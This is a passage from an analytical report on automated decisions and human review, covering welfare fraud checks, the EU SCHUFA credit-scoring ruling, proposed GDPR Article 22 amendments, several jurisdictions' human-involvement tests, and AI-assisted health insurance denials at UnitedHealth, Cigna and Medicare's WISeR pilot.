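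The average gain also doesn't show who bears the burden. The 590 honest people might be mostly older claimants or foreigners, who could reasonably object that they are being burdened for everyone else's convenience.

### Random checks, hidden scores and published outcomes

An agency can choose some files at random and still keep most of the advantage of targeting. With the same assumed rates, 1,000 targeted checks would find 145 fraudulent requests. If the agency chose 100 of the 1,000 files at random, it would find about 136. It would find about nine fewer cases, but it would learn how much fraud the model misses and get training data that the model did not select.

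The UK department does something like this by combining samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means the same fraction of each. If half the sample were high-risk instead, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the model's referrals, so the model could never appear more than twice as effective. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) quotes the department telling Parliament that it has no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure how many requests are fraudulent, so the sample evidently has limits.

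Comparing error rates between groups takes a large sample. If 1,000 random checks find 50 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. If 100 of those checks are on members of a minority group and find five errors, the interval for that group runs from about 2 to 11 per cent, which is too wide to show whether the model treats them fairly. The agency would have to pool several years of checks or sample small groups more heavily.

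Hiding the score and the reason for selection from the official helps her judge the file on its contents and makes the outcomes more trustworthy as training data, but it doesn't change who is selected. In the two-group example, the investigators already judge perfectly, and group A still receives 50 penalties to group B's 10. Hiding this information can also slow the official down, because she has to search the whole file for a problem the model may have located.

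Publishing outcomes would let outsiders find such a disparity, provided the agency reports on both the people the model flagged and those it did not. For each group, the useful figures are the number of claims, the number checked, the number cleared, how long they waited, and the error rate in the random sample. The UK department has published ratios between groups, but readers can't calculate the number of people from these. The minister gave none of the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic requested in the October 2026 parliamentary question.

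## Credit scores and the bank's final say

The UK benefits department runs both the model that selects a claim and the office that pays it. In consumer credit, separate companies often do these jobs. A credit agency calculates a person's score and sells it to banks, which then decide whether to lend. The agency can argue that it makes no decisions about anyone, while the bank can say that its staff make them. In December 2023, the EU's highest court rejected the agency's argument.

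### A refused loan and a score of 85.96 per cent

The case began when a lender turned down a German woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA's score is a statistical prediction made without a language model. The agency places a person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will repay about as reliably as they did.

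OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA gave her score as 85.96 per cent. It described its method in broad terms but kept the inputs and their weights secret, citing business confidentiality. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the central question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

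### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU treats this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Three conditions must all hold:

| Condition | How the Court applied it to the score |
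|---|---|
| There is a decision | The term is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay |
| It is based solely on automated processing | SCHUFA calculates the score automatically, and this is profiling |
| It has legal or similarly significant effects | A bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low |

For the second condition, the Court looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not how the bank refused the loan. A loan officer's final decision therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22. The officer's conduct matters only under the third condition, because refusing nearly everyone with a low score is evidence that the score has a serious effect.

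The Court concluded that producing the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether the EU's AI Act would treat the score as preparatory under Article 6(3) is a separate question. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to jobseekers' scores.

The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information. The bank might owe it but usually could not provide it, because it had bought the score without knowing how SCHUFA calculated it. Two companies could then avoid a duty that a bank with its own scoring model would have to meet.

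A score that counts as an automated decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Wiesbaden court considered only authorisation by law, and had serious doubts about the German statute because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left the statute for that court to assess, but added that national law can't set aside the GDPR's general principles or fix in advance the balance between the interests of agencies and individuals.

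### What counts as drawing strongly

The judgment does not give a percentage, and the most obvious statistic can be misleading. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 applications:

| | Loan refused | Loan granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Good score | 300 | 500 | 800 |

The bank's decision matches the score in 690 cases, an agreement rate of 69 per cent. The bank can truthfully say that it also considers income and existing debts and departs from the score in almost a third of cases, but 300 of its 310 departures are refusals of people with good scores. It refuses 95 per cent of applicants with low scores, so the other factors hardly ever help them. The finding in OQ's case concerned only people with low scores.

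The 95 per cent figure doesn't measure the score's influence either, because the bank might have refused 180 of the 200 people without the score, or only 60. The Court did not ask how many the bank would have refused without it. It relied on the finding that banks almost always refuse when the score is too low, and described the score's role as "determining". A bank that would have refused most of these people anyway could argue that the score had little influence on its decisions.

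Counting refusals also misses the terms of a loan. The Wiesbaden court observed that the score normally determines "whether and how" a company will contract with someone. A lender that accepts nearly everyone but charges people with low scores twice the interest may rely on the score just as heavily, but the table above would not show it.

### Who has the evidence

The applicant sees one refusal, and the agency may see only the scores it sold. The bank has the figures for the whole table, but its conduct does not make the agency's score unlawful. An applicant who brings a claim against the agency therefore needs evidence from the bank, which may not be a party to the case.

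OQ did not have this difficulty before the CJEU, because the Wiesbaden court had already described how banks behave and the CJEU took that description as given. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing, two lawyers at Bird & Bird, call that description questionable. In their experience, credit agencies usually tell lenders in their contracts to consider other factors and not rely solely on the score. They also dispute the view, taken by Hamburg's data protection authority among others, that the ruling applies to AI-based decision systems more generally. They argue that producing a score falls outside Article 22 if the score is only one factor and does not settle the outcome.

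They are right that the ruling covers only scores that play a determining role. But the contracts are weak evidence that banks follow them. A bank whose contract tells it to consider other factors could still refuse 95 per cent of low scorers, as in the example. Practice in Polish job centres similarly differed from the handbook. A court needs to know how often applicants with low scores got loans.

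### An agency's responsibility for its customers

If the ruling depends on how a lender uses the score, the same score of 85.96 per cent could count as a decision when one bank buys it but only as information when another does. Genicot thinks this is hard to apply in practice. The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point the agency cannot know how every customer will use the score, and those customers may include landlords, employers and insurers.

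As one solution, he suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to a rule in the US Fair Credit Reporting Act that requires only disclosure. Agencies must tell people their score and the main factors that lowered it, for a reasonable fee, whatever the score is later used for. Treating every score as a decision would be simpler to administer, but it would also extend Article 22's prohibition to scores that a lender barely considers, unless legislators separated the duty to explain a score from the ban on producing it.

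Holding SCHUFA answerable for conduct it does not control is less unfair than it may seem, because the agency chooses its customers and writes the contracts. It could require each lender to report what share of low scorers it accepts, check a sample of these reports and stop supplying lenders that use the score as a fixed cutoff. The agency can't supervise individual loan officers, but it can find out whether a lender refuses 95 per cent of low scorers or 60 per cent, so it is partly responsible for not knowing if it never asks.

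There is also a perverse incentive. An agency benefits legally if its customers appear to rely less on the score, and a bank can create that appearance by adding a brief review by an employee, whether or not the review changes any outcomes.

### German courts, a lapsed bill and a simpler score

After the ruling, SCHUFA said most of its customers had described its scores as important but not usually decisive on their own. Its defence had shifted from who makes the decision to how much the score affects it.

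German courts have since ruled differently on claims for damages. The regional court in Bamberg awarded one claimant 1,000 euros in 2025, while other courts dismissed claims because the claimants had not shown that any company had relied heavily on the score. In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court ruled in November 2025, more than seven years after her complaint, that SCHUFA had not explained her score well enough.

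The German government approved a bill in February 2024 to give credit scoring a firmer legal basis. It would have allowed agencies to create scores but barred them from using data such as home addresses and social media activity. The bill lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed and an early election followed in 2025.

SCHUFA also redesigned its score for 2026. The new score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve published criteria, so people can see how their total is calculated. This makes it easier to explain than the old score, but it doesn't settle whether the score is an automated decision, because a lender can still refuse everyone below a cutoff.

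### The explanation owed to the person scored

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU addressed how much an agency must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check rated her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result.

The Court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough, because most people could not understand either. It may be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

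Suppose an applicant has a credit score of 610, and opening a new credit card two months ago lowered her score by 45 points. The agency could tell her that she would have had 655 without the card. She can then check whether the card is hers. This kind of explanation works well for a points system, but it is less informative when a model combines its inputs in complicated ways. For example, changing either of two facts alone might have no effect, while changing both would add 60 points.

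An agency's explanation also covers only the score. The card led to this applicant's refusal if the bank requires 640 points, but made no difference if the bank requires 700. The agency may not know the cutoff, just as the bank does not know the weights. The SCHUFA judgment requires the agency to explain its calculation, but the applicant still needs the bank's rule to understand the refusal.

The Court did not let trade secrecy automatically defeat her request. When an agency claims that information is secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. Under this approach, SCHUFA's blanket refusal to reveal its inputs and weights to OQ would be hard to defend. An agency may still be able to keep its full formula confidential, since the formula alone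 would not satisfy the duty to explain.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws on data and technology. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. That wording replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed if one of the exceptions applies. It also made a decision eligible for the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

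The second change matters more for credit. Someone can currently object that an automated refusal is not necessary for a loan contract, because a loan officer could have assessed the application. The Commission's wording would remove that objection. Boardman and Lölfing think an agency could already argue that its score is necessary for the contract between the lender and the applicant, and the change would make this argument easier. The CJEU's holding that a score can be a decision would still stand, but the amendment could make many more such decisions lawful.

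The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, has changed its position more than once. Its first draft, in February 2026, dropped the amendment. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), saying that the Commission's version could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings. The next draft restored the amendment in a different form at the request of several governments, according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). That draft kept the present structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions, and the idea that people have a right not to be subject to such decisions.

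The 21 May version, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the easier contract exception in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law. The recital states that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The Council therefore restored the language of a right but kept much of the practical change.

The package would also affect requests for an explanation. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests from people who use their access rights for purposes other than protecting their data. The Council's May draft would instead require an organisation to demonstrate an "abusive intention", and one of its examples is a request made to harm a judicial procedure. How courts read that example would matter a lot to refused applicants, who may need the agency's explanation to bring a claim.

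*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a November 2026 article, describes how drivers for Uber and Ola used access requests to learn about the systems that managed them. An Amsterdam appeal court upheld their claims in 2023. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed amendments to such cases and concluded that similar results would be harder to achieve. Their exercise is hypothetical, but in these cases, as in credit, the company holds the evidence that the person needs.

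The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and may have changed the May wording before then. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb counts more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy. The Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

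### Three other tests of human involvement

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026, replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify.

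A UK lender, unlike one in the EU, no longer needs a special exception to automate a refusal, unless it relies on sensitive data such as health records. It must instead tell the applicant about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements are more specific than the British ones. They concern how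 the reviewer works, and a high rate of agreement with the system does not by itself show that a reviewer fails them.

Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as passed, instead covers any system that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision, including one about a loan. An output is a substantial factor if it helps make the decision and could change the outcome. Having a human reviewer does not exempt the system. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so a lender should check the text now in force before relying on the 2024 wording.

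### One loan officer who nearly always follows the score

Suppose a loan officer has full authority to approve applications with low scores. In a year she receives 200 of them and refuses 194, or 97 per cent. Two very different ways of working could produce that refusal rate.

In one version, she studies each applicant's payslips and debts. Without the score, she would have refused 170 of the 200, so the score accounts for at least 24 refusals. In the other version, she looks only at the score and clicks "refuse". If she had been made to judge the files without it, she would have refused 60, so the score accounts for at least 134 refusals.

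| Test | If she studies the file | If she reads only the score |
|---|---|---|
| EU: is the agency's score a decision? | Probably, though the agency could dispute its influence | Yes |
| EU: is the bank's refusal solely automated? | No | Probably |
| UK: is there meaningful human involvement? | Probably | Probably not |
| California: does the technology substantially replace her? | No | Yes |
| Colorado, 2024 wording: is the score a substantial factor? | Yes | Yes |

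The two EU rows differ because they concern separate companies. EU regulators' guidance requires a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change a decision, and to do more than make a token gesture. Careful review by the bank can therefore take its refusal outside Article 22, but SCHUFA's calculation remains automated. The review can reduce the score's effect on the outcome, though at 97 per cent that would be difficult to show without a trial in which the score is hidden.

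The British and Californian tests both depend on facts that can't be learned from the refusal rate. Useful evidence would include how long she had each file open, whether she looked at the payslips, and why she granted the six exceptions. The six approvals prove that she had the power to depart from the score, but not that she considered doing so in the other 194 cases. California's rules may not apply to this bank, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the personal information that federal financial privacy law covers.

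Under the Colorado wording, the result is the same in both versions because a score only has to be capable of changing the outcome. This avoids arguing about her state of mind, but it also treats a score that causes 24 loan refusals the same as one that causes 134. The 2024 law does, however, deem banks compliant if they are supervised under sufficiently similar rules on AI.

The choice of test determines what the applicants can demand. If the officer studies the files, the 24 people who lost a loan because of the score have no right under California's rules to an explanation of the technology or a chance to opt out of it. Under Colorado's wording, they would be entitled to the reasons for the refusal, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. In the EU, they could ask the agency to explain the score, but only if they can show that it played a determining role.

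## Care predictions and the denial of health insurance claims

UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, uses a model to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. The company says that only a doctor can refuse to pay for more time, but in a lawsuit over the care of elderly patients, patients and their families allege that the prediction replaced the doctor's decision. The refusal rate alone does not show whether a doctor made the decision, just as a loan officer's refusal rate does not show whether she read the files.

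### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Medicare is the public health insurance for older Americans. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits for a fixed payment per member. After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient often moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there, as long as the patient still needs that care. Because its payment is fixed, a private insurer saves money if the patient leaves sooner.

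UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these stays with a tool called nH Predict. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool in 2023 for the health news site STAT, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their articles. Staff enter the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, such as how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The tool compares him with similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimates his therapy hours, length of stay and discharge date. nH Predict is therefore a learned model, though not a language model.

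The tool predicts when similar patients left, not when this patient can safely leave. Some people in the database will have gone home early because they could not pay, and others because they had family to look after them. Also, if similar patients stayed an average of 17 days but anywhere from 8 to 35, 17 days will be too short for many of them.

### The 1 per cent target

An estimate like this helps staff plan, for example by ordering a walking frame or arranging home care before the patient leaves. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that they found it helpful but objected to how managers used it.

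According to internal documents, naviHealth's 2022 goal for case managers was to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days. It tightened the goal to less than 1 per cent for 2023. The goal applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so if the tool predicted a combined 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total.

One case manager had 27 patients. If the tool had predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and the target would allow fewer than five extra days across all 27. One patient who needed an extra week would exceed that allowance unless others left early. Some patients did leave early, and the 2023 goal counted these short stays.

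Former staff said they could be disciplined for missing the target. One, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing it and for filing documents late. In a training document, the company told staff that if a nursing home considered a patient unsafe to leave, they should point out that the prediction already allowed for severity and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company replied that the document was meant to draw out evidence, that the target was one of several performance measures, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care.

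The reporting is based on documents and accounts from a few former employees, so it is good evidence that the target existed but weaker evidence of how managers enforced it across the company.

### The case against UnitedHealth

The suit began in November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers.

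UnitedHealth gives its fullest account of the process in a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all of them doctors. The two sides disagree as follows:

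| Issue | Plaintiffs or former staff | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Who denies care | The company used nH Predict in place of doctors | Only doctors deny care, without relying on the tool |
| Review dates | Staff had to time reviews so that patients left on the predicted date | Coordinators use the tool to help set review dates, but make the final choice |
| Staff targets | Staff had to follow the prediction or face discipline | No target determines coverage |
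| Reversals on appeal | About 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, and the company knew it | Denies the allegation |

Even by the company's own account of review dates, the model has some influence on coverage. A patient whose review falls on day 16 can lose coverage on day 17, whereas one whose review falls on day 25 has nine more days to recover before the review. This difference can arise even if the doctor judges both files fairly and never sees a prediction.

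Ross and Herman also found a case in which a doctor did cite the prediction. In 2019 a naviHealth medical director referred to the estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that Frances Walter, aged 85, no longer qualified for care. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". But Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. The company's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining dispute is whether it kept that promise. The court could therefore resolve the dispute without deciding whether the denials were medically correct.

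A second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence they would need. In March a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, the company's internal AI Review Board, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators. Some of these documents go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealthcare's plans began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after. The company does not have to disclose the source code or the data. The judge expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

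In September, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court has so far ruled on which claims may proceed and what evidence the company must produce, and has not found that the tool denied anyone care.

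### Rising denial rates

Investigators outside the court have already begun to compare practice before and after 2019. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 per cent of requests for prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before care begins) for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022.

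The increase can't be attributed to one tool, because several things changed at the same time. UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of its reviews, and in early 2021 it tested a different model that made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the minutes of an internal committee, denials rose because the model found evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. That may be true, but a model that only searches for reasons to refuse would also increase denials.

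naviHealth's denial rates were also highest where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. In June 2024 naviHealth denied 73 per cent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. For skilled nursing facilities, the figure was 14 per cent. Insurers can evidently refuse a great deal of care without this model.

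### What appeals reveal about other denials

The "90 per cent error rate" that press reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, where it is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), provides better data. Across 19 insurers in June 2024, patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of denied requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. The insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials that were appealed.

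Applied to 1,000 denials, these rates give 180 appeals, of which 171 succeed and 9 fail. Nobody has re-examined the other 820. If a reversal means that the denial was wrong, the error rate lies between

171 / 1,000 = 17.1 per cent, if every unappealed denial was right, and

(171 + 820) / 1,000 = 99.1 per cent, if every one was wrong.

If 30 per cent of the unappealed denials were wrong, the overall error rate would be 41.7 per cent. By the complaint's figures, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of those appeals, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent, which is too wide a range to be useful.

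People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the reversal rate overstates the error rate. But very ill patients with no family to help may give up on equally strong cases. Reversals also depend on the insurer's conduct. For inpatient rehabilitation, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found reversal rates from 14 to 86 per cent across insurers. Some reversals may follow the submission of documents that the first reviewer never had.

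None of this excuses a reversal rate of 95 per cent. The inspector general reasonably concludes that some patients were refused necessary care, and at least 171 people in the example had to appeal to be admitted. To estimate how many others were wrongly refused, independent doctors could review a random sample of the 820.

Even then, the result would not be nH Predict's error rate. The inspector general's figure of 97 per cent for naviHealth comes from data on requests for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth Group told the court that coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such requests in May 2023. If that is correct, the figure describes denials made without the tool, although *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, by the care providers' association LeadingAge, treats it as evidence that algorithms get decisions wrong. The data also do not cover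 stays that the insurer ended, which are the main subject of the lawsuit.

### Cigna's PxDx

A doctor's signature on a denial can be a formality even when no prediction is involved. Cigna, another large insurer, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure acceptable. If it isn't, the claim goes to a doctor for denial. Such a list is a simple rule engine and need not involve a learned model.

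In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna records, that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, the work would have taken 10,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor said he could submit 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

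Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it had used PxDx for years to check the codes on common, low-cost procedures and pay doctors faster. Cigna added that these reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care, but the reviews can still leave the patient with a bill.

Cigna's defence is partly sound, because a correct list applied to a correctly coded claim gives the right answer however briefly a doctor looks at it. But neither the list nor a doctor who has 1.2 seconds can take account of a patient whose unusual history justifies the test. The doctor then signs the program's decision without exercising any medical judgement, which is a mild form of the moral crumple zone.

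The figure remains contested in court. In October 2026, patients suing Cigna in California asked to represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

### State laws on who may deny care

California responded with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It covers AI, algorithms and other software that health plans use to judge medical necessity, so it also applies to tools as simple as PxDx. Only a doctor or another qualified professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. A tool also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, as a bare length-of-stay estimate essentially does.

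Two later laws use different wording. Texas's SB 815, from 2025, bars reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". A court might apply this to a score that sways a doctor's judgement, or only to systems that issue part of the decision themselves. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

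Signing denials in batches would be very hard to defend under the California or Arizona law. A length-of-stay target would be easier to defend, because none of the three laws limits the targets that an insurer gives the staff who prepare the file. None of them sets a minimum time for a review either.

They also would not have helped the Lokken family, because federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Few of the family's claims survived for the same reason. The federal rule for these plans, in force since 2024, requires insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual's circumstances, not from software that ignores them.

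### WISeR pays vendors from the savings

In January 2026 the federal government introduced AI screening into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. "Model" here means a payment scheme, not a learned model. WISeR covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

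Each state has one private vendor, whose software compares a doctor's request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. The software may not refuse a request by itself. A licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Doctors may skip the request, but the vendor reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays.

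The vendors receive a share of the money that Medicare saves. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* sets out how this works for reviews after treatment. CMS takes the amount Medicare would have paid for the denied service, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the vendor's accuracy and speed. With invented rates, if the discount removes 10 per cent and the payment rate is 15 per cent, a denied claim for $1,000 earns the vendor

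$1,000 × 0.90 × 0.15 = $135

before the quality adjustment. The formula pays nothing for a claim that the vendor approves.

CMS maintains that vendors have no incentive to deny requests for prior authorisation, only to decide correctly the first time. DLA Piper (2026) explains that CMS will monitor denials and can cut a vendor's payments or remove it from the scheme. But if wrongful denials raise a vendor's savings by 10 per cent, the quality adjustment has to lower its payments by more than 9 per cent to cancel the gain. CMS also has to find the wrongful denials, and for the reasons above, appeals will reveal only some of them.

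The first results came out in October 2026. Two researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, as HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports:

| | Change per month | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Visits for epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| Visits for other WISeR services | −56.3 | −19.5% |

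These figures imply an overall fall of about 16 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not require authorisation, so the scheme probably caused the decline. But Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they cannot yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

The study also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of paperwork, because it compares states that have AI-assisted authorisation with states that have no authorisation. Some of the fall may have come from doctors who stopped requesting injections because of the paperwork. To measure the software's effect, CMS would have to let clinicians review some requests without it.

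Patients and doctors have reported long delays. *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026) covers a Seattle news conference where patients, including an 83-year-old, described their struggles. In the program's first three months, CMS sent at least four of the six vendors requests for information or for plans to correct problems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of these requests by suing CMS.

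Cohere Health, the vendor in Texas, says it never uses its technology to deny care, only to automate approvals. Yet HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that officials there estimated that only 62 per cent of requests succeeded on the first try. Both statements can be true. If software approves the easy requests, clinicians receive only the rest, and they know that the software did not approve them. A clinician prone to automation bias may treat a file's arrival as a sign that something is wrong with it.

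### The clinician, the insurer and the vendor

The clinician who signs the decision has the most visible duty under the rules, which is to examine the individual patient. Since a 1987 federal ruling, *Fox v. Bowen*, Medicare's contractors have not been allowed to replace that examination with rules of thumb. But the clinician can judge only what is in the file. When naviHealth staff complained in 2021 that a doctor kept overruling their recommendations for more care, a supervisor told them that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading" everything they wrote.

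The insurer decides how many files a reviewer gets, who prepares them and what targets those preparers have. CMS also holds insurers responsible for their contractors' compliance with Medicare rules. A vendor can be responsible for its tool's accuracy and for warning customers about the limits of an estimate. These roles are hard to separate. UnitedHealth owns both the insurer and naviHealth, and each WISeR vendor runs the software, carries out the reviews and profits from the savings.

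Targets can restore a model's influence even if the doctor never sees its output. Suppose 100 patients reach their predicted discharge date. Without a target, coordinators extend 60 stays themselves and refer the other 40 patients to a doctor, who ends payment for 30 of them. With a target, coordinators become reluctant to approve extra days, so they extend 40 stays and refer 60 patients. If the doctor again ends payment for three-quarters of those referred, denials rise from 30 to 45.

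A doctor signed all 45 denials and no coordinator denied anything, so the company has kept to its formal rule. The prediction still accounts for 15 of the denials, because the target was based on it. These 15 would not occur if the doctor recognised that coordinators would normally have kept the 20 additional patients in care. To recognise this, the doctor would have to read each file carefully and have no stake in the target.

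An insurer could keep the estimate for planning discharges and drop it from staff evaluations. Regulators could ask for the targets, as the Minnesota court did, and check a random sample of ended stays. The Senate subcommittee's staff proposed expanding the rules for insurers' review committees so that predictive tools do not unduly influence human reviewers. The inspector general asked CMS to fix whatever was causing so many reversals and to find out why denial rates varied so much between insurers and contractors. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject those recommendations.

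## The European test for auxiliary AI systems

The American laws on insurance denials mostly regulate who may sign a denial. The EU's AI Act regulates the tool, and many of its duties depend on the use the tool's maker intends. A system with only a minor role in a sensitive decision can be exempt from most of these duties, so the Act has to define what counts as an auxiliary task.

### Listed uses and the exemption

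Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI in eight areas, such as border control and education. The listed uses include evaluating who qualifies for essential public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing health insurance, and helping judges research and interpret facts and law. A system meant for a listed use is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

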